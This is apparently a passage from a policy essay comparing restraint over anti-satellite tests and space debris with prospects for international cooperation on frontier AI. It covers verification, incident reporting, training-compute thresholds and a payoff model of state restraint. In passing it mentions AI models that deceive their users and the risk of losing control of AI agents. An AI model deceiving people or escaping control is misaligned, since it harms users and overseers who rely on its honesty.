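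The debris engineers could examine a cracked tank wall, agree that it had caused the explosions, and drain the tanks on later flights. AI researchers have no agreed remedy for a model that deceives its users, and they disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. They may find it easier to agree on how to measure and check models than on how to make them safe.

Bucknall and colleagues examine which kinds of safety research rivals could share. They ask whether cooperation would make AI in general more capable, help a rival catch up, expose secrets, or give a partner a chance to do harm. The table summarises their assessment.

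| Area | Examples | Main risks of sharing | Suitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing a run used; confirming the results of an audit | Revealing details of chips or data centres; a partner might plant a hidden flaw | Better |
| Protocols | Safety frameworks; common rules for reporting incidents | Few secrets involved, but states may bend standards to suit their own industries | Better |
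| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | Others could use them to build more capable models; a partner might tamper with them | Harder |
| Evaluations | Methods for testing what a model can do | Methods that bring out hidden abilities; secrets about weapons or cyberattacks | Harder |

The ranking compares whole areas, and each contains exceptions. For example, rivals could safely share tests for false or biased content. In verification, they could reduce the danger of hidden flaws by developing the tools openly and paying people who find them. The ranking also covers only the risks, so it does not show where cooperation would do the most good.

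Rivals have started with verification before. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped the two governments make progress on treaties limiting such tests. A similar exercise for AI could start with one data centre in each country and a training run that neither country considers secret.

### A damaging event short of disaster

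Explosions of Delta and Ariane rocket stages prompted engineers to change how they handled leftover fuel, and the American pledge on anti-satellite tests came five months after Russia's test. Earlier damage can also change what states gain from restraint. In Jain and Rao's model, enough old debris leads every nation to regulate satellites without payments from the others.

But damage in orbit has not always led states to stop testing. The United States and the Soviet Union carried out more high-altitude nuclear tests after Starfish Prime had damaged satellites. The 1963 test ban owed more to fallout and strategy than to the damaged satellites, and UNIDIR's *The long shadow of the nuclear age on space security governance* (2025) calls it an act of "strategic restraint" as well as an environmental measure. Russia tested an anti-satellite weapon in 2021 despite the outcry over China's test in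 2007.

Baker and colleagues expect a severe AI incident or near miss to make governments more willing to cooperate. They compare such an event to the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which even rivals worked together fairly quickly. Both were much bigger shocks than anything AI has caused so far. The break-in at Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause some work, but the damage was small and no government has limited AI development in response.

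What people learn from an event matters too. In the threshold experiments, a warning seemed to help only when it narrowed down where the danger was. Everyone could count the fragments from China's test and calculate how long they would stay in orbit. After an AI incident, the company responsible holds much of the evidence, and it may not be clear how close the system came to something worse. Victims in another country might also mistake the incident for a deliberate attack, which would make cooperation harder.

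### A leading power with the most to lose

The United States has by far the most satellites, and this large stake has made it careful about debris without making it give up weapons. It was the first country to make the test pledge and to require companies to remove satellites within five years. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says it has an "outsized interest" in limiting debris because its economy and armed forces both rely on satellites. But it also destroyed a satellite in 1985 and, by its own account, now has weapons in orbit.

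American companies also lead in AI, and the United States depends so much on computers that it has a lot to lose if AI systems attack them. But it also has the most to gain from continuing to develop AI. Unlike limits on debris, which protect American satellites, a limit on AI would hold back the country's most valuable products.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, take this argument furthest. They expect China to support limits because it is behind, ignore them at home, and benefit while American companies obey. They want the United States to develop AI as fast as possible and deny China advanced chips. They would be right that an agreement would hurt the leader if only one side kept it.

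A limit that both sides kept could help the leader, because a freeze would preserve the American lead. That is why some critics distrust a leading company that proposes to slow the race. Whether a limit would help or hurt the leader therefore depends on whether each side can check the other's compliance, which is possible today only for the largest sites. For now, the leader's large stake in avoiding disaster gives it a weaker reason for restraint in AI than in orbit.

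### A narrow rule that is easy to define

The test pledge forbids one act, and the wreckage shows whether a state has committed it. States have found it much harder to agree on what counts as a threatening approach by a satellite or as "long-lived" debris. Lamberth and Scharre find a similar pattern in the history of war, where outright bans have usually worked better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

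Narrow rules are also easy to get around. The pledge does not cover weapons already in orbit. The United States has admitted to having some, and China reportedly fired one in October 2026. Before the First World War, governments banned poison gas only in projectiles. At Ypres in 1915, the German army released chlorine from canisters instead.

An AI rule could be similarly narrow, but nobody has agreed where to draw the line. The lowest and highest proposed bans on training differ by a factor of a thousand. One proposal would start monitoring at 10²² calculations, and two others would start licensing at 10²⁵. Any of these thresholds would be clear, but Baker and colleagues stress that a government could confirm that a training run stayed below the limit without knowing whether the limit had prevented the danger. OpenAI's perplexity measure has a similar weakness, since a model can become more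 capable at the same score.

Governments have sometimes banned a purpose instead of setting technical limits. The ban on blinding lasers covers weapons designed to blind people permanently, whatever their power, and has succeeded so far. Banning a purpose would be harder with general-purpose AI, because the same model can find a security flaw for someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it. The statements by Washington and Beijing that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons are narrower, but neither country can check whether the other complies.

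### Objections to the comparison

Missiles have destroyed satellites in only five tests, which is too few to work out the effect of each of the seven conditions. If each condition either holds or fails, they can combine in 128 ways. The disposal records of thousands of satellites and the wider history of arms control add to the evidence. Lamberth and Scharre, who look at cases from medieval crossbows to cluster munitions, also conclude that restraint is more likely when a weapon has little military value, the rule is clear, few countries have to agree and each can check the others. Their evidence is not entirely independent, because Soviet–American restraint over anti-satellite weapons is one of their cases.

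The conditions also overlap, because several affect the same term in the payoff rule, by which a state goes ahead when B > s·D + R. The return of harm and the leader's stake both concern s, the share of the damage that falls on the state itself. Narrow rules often require little sacrifice because they forbid less, so narrowness and low sacrifice both lower B, the benefit a state gives up. Visibility and a clear definition raise R, the loss of reputation, because other governments can blame a state only if they know what it did and that it broke a rule. Expert agreement and damaging events change governments' estimates of the damage, D. The conditions should therefore count as evidence about four quantities, and meeting five of seven does not make restraint five-sevenths likely.

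States may have given up destructive anti-satellite tests simply because they had little use for them. Lamberth and Scharre note that governments have mostly banned chemical weapons but kept nuclear ones, which are far worse, because nuclear weapons are more useful to them. If so, the orbital record holds few lessons for AI, which many governments consider decisive.

The orbital case applies only partly to AI. States kept their anti-satellite weapons, which they value, but gave up a way of testing them that harmed everyone. AI developers might likewise keep competing on capability while giving up practices that create shared danger and bring little advantage, such as testing powerful agents on computers connected to the internet. They would lose some benefit by doing so, and any danger that comes from capability itself would remain.

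**Slow and sudden harm.** Debris builds up over decades, so governments had time to learn. Twenty-one years passed between the Delta fix of 1981 and the guidelines of 2002. Amodei, by contrast, fears that AI agents could cause enormous damage within six to twelve months.

A near-term disaster would give governments a stronger reason to act than a distant one. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, a loss five years away still counts for about 91 per cent of its full value, while one 200 years away hardly counts. Governments can also make rules before a danger arrives, as they did when they banned blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in orbit before armed forces depended on them. But if the first serious failure of an AI system left no chance of recovery, nobody could learn from it, and nothing in the orbital record shows how to deal with that.

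**Companies and states.** Governments ran the early space programmes, while companies build frontier AI. Harding concedes that the drafters of the Outer Space Treaty did not anticipate companies like SpaceX, and that the treaty cannot deal with debris. Orbit has since become more like AI, as one company now owns most of the working satellites. Regulators control such companies through licences, which have made some voluntary debris guidelines binding. The Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for their space companies, and no treaty does the same for AI companies. Governments could still pass AI licensing laws without one.

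A bigger difference is that AI models spread more easily than rockets. Using a trained model takes far less computing than training it, and anyone can copy a model once its developer releases it or someone steals it. Lamberth and Scharre report that open versions of GPT-3 and DALL·E, two leading models of their time, appeared within 14 and 15 months. An agreement among the few countries able to train frontier models might delay the spread of a dangerous ability but could not reverse it.

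Dodge and Hochberg call it a "category error" to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and limit. The same model might write a legal brief and a fraudulent email, with nothing for an inspector to see. They do not discuss orbit, but the objection would apply to most comparisons with arms control.

The debris rules and the test pledge restrict acts that cause shared harm rather than counting weapons, and an AI rule could do the same. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on controlling chips, including those already in circulation, which would require much of the tracking that an agreement would need, though their evidence of smuggled chips shows how difficult this is.

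The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* argues that nuclear arms control, with its red lines, declared thresholds and crisis channels, is a good model for AI rules but a poor one for enforcing them, because neither Washington nor Beijing could be sure that the other had stopped.

The table gives an overall judgement on each condition, together with the part of the payoff rule that it affects.

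| Condition | Part of the payoff rule | Evidence from orbit | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm comes back to whoever causes it | s | Mostly supports it; Russia in 2021 is the main exception | Holds for loss of control if leaders believe the danger is real; weak for misuse |
| Others can see and trace breaches | R | Partly supports it; some states broke rules in plain sight | Holds for the largest data centres; fails for small sites and research |
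| Restraint costs little advantage | B | Supports it most consistently | Holds for shared standards and incident reports; fails for limits on capability |
| Experts agree before diplomats bargain | Beliefs about D | Supports it for accidents, much less for weapons | Partly holds; researchers have contact but no agreed remedy |
| A damaging event comes first | Beliefs about D | Mixed | Partly holds; the events so far have been small |
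| The leading power has the most to lose | s | Supports it for debris, not for weapons | Doubtful; the leader also gains most by continuing |
| The rule is narrow and easy to define | B and R | Supports it, although states can work around such rules | Not yet; proposed limits differ a thousandfold |
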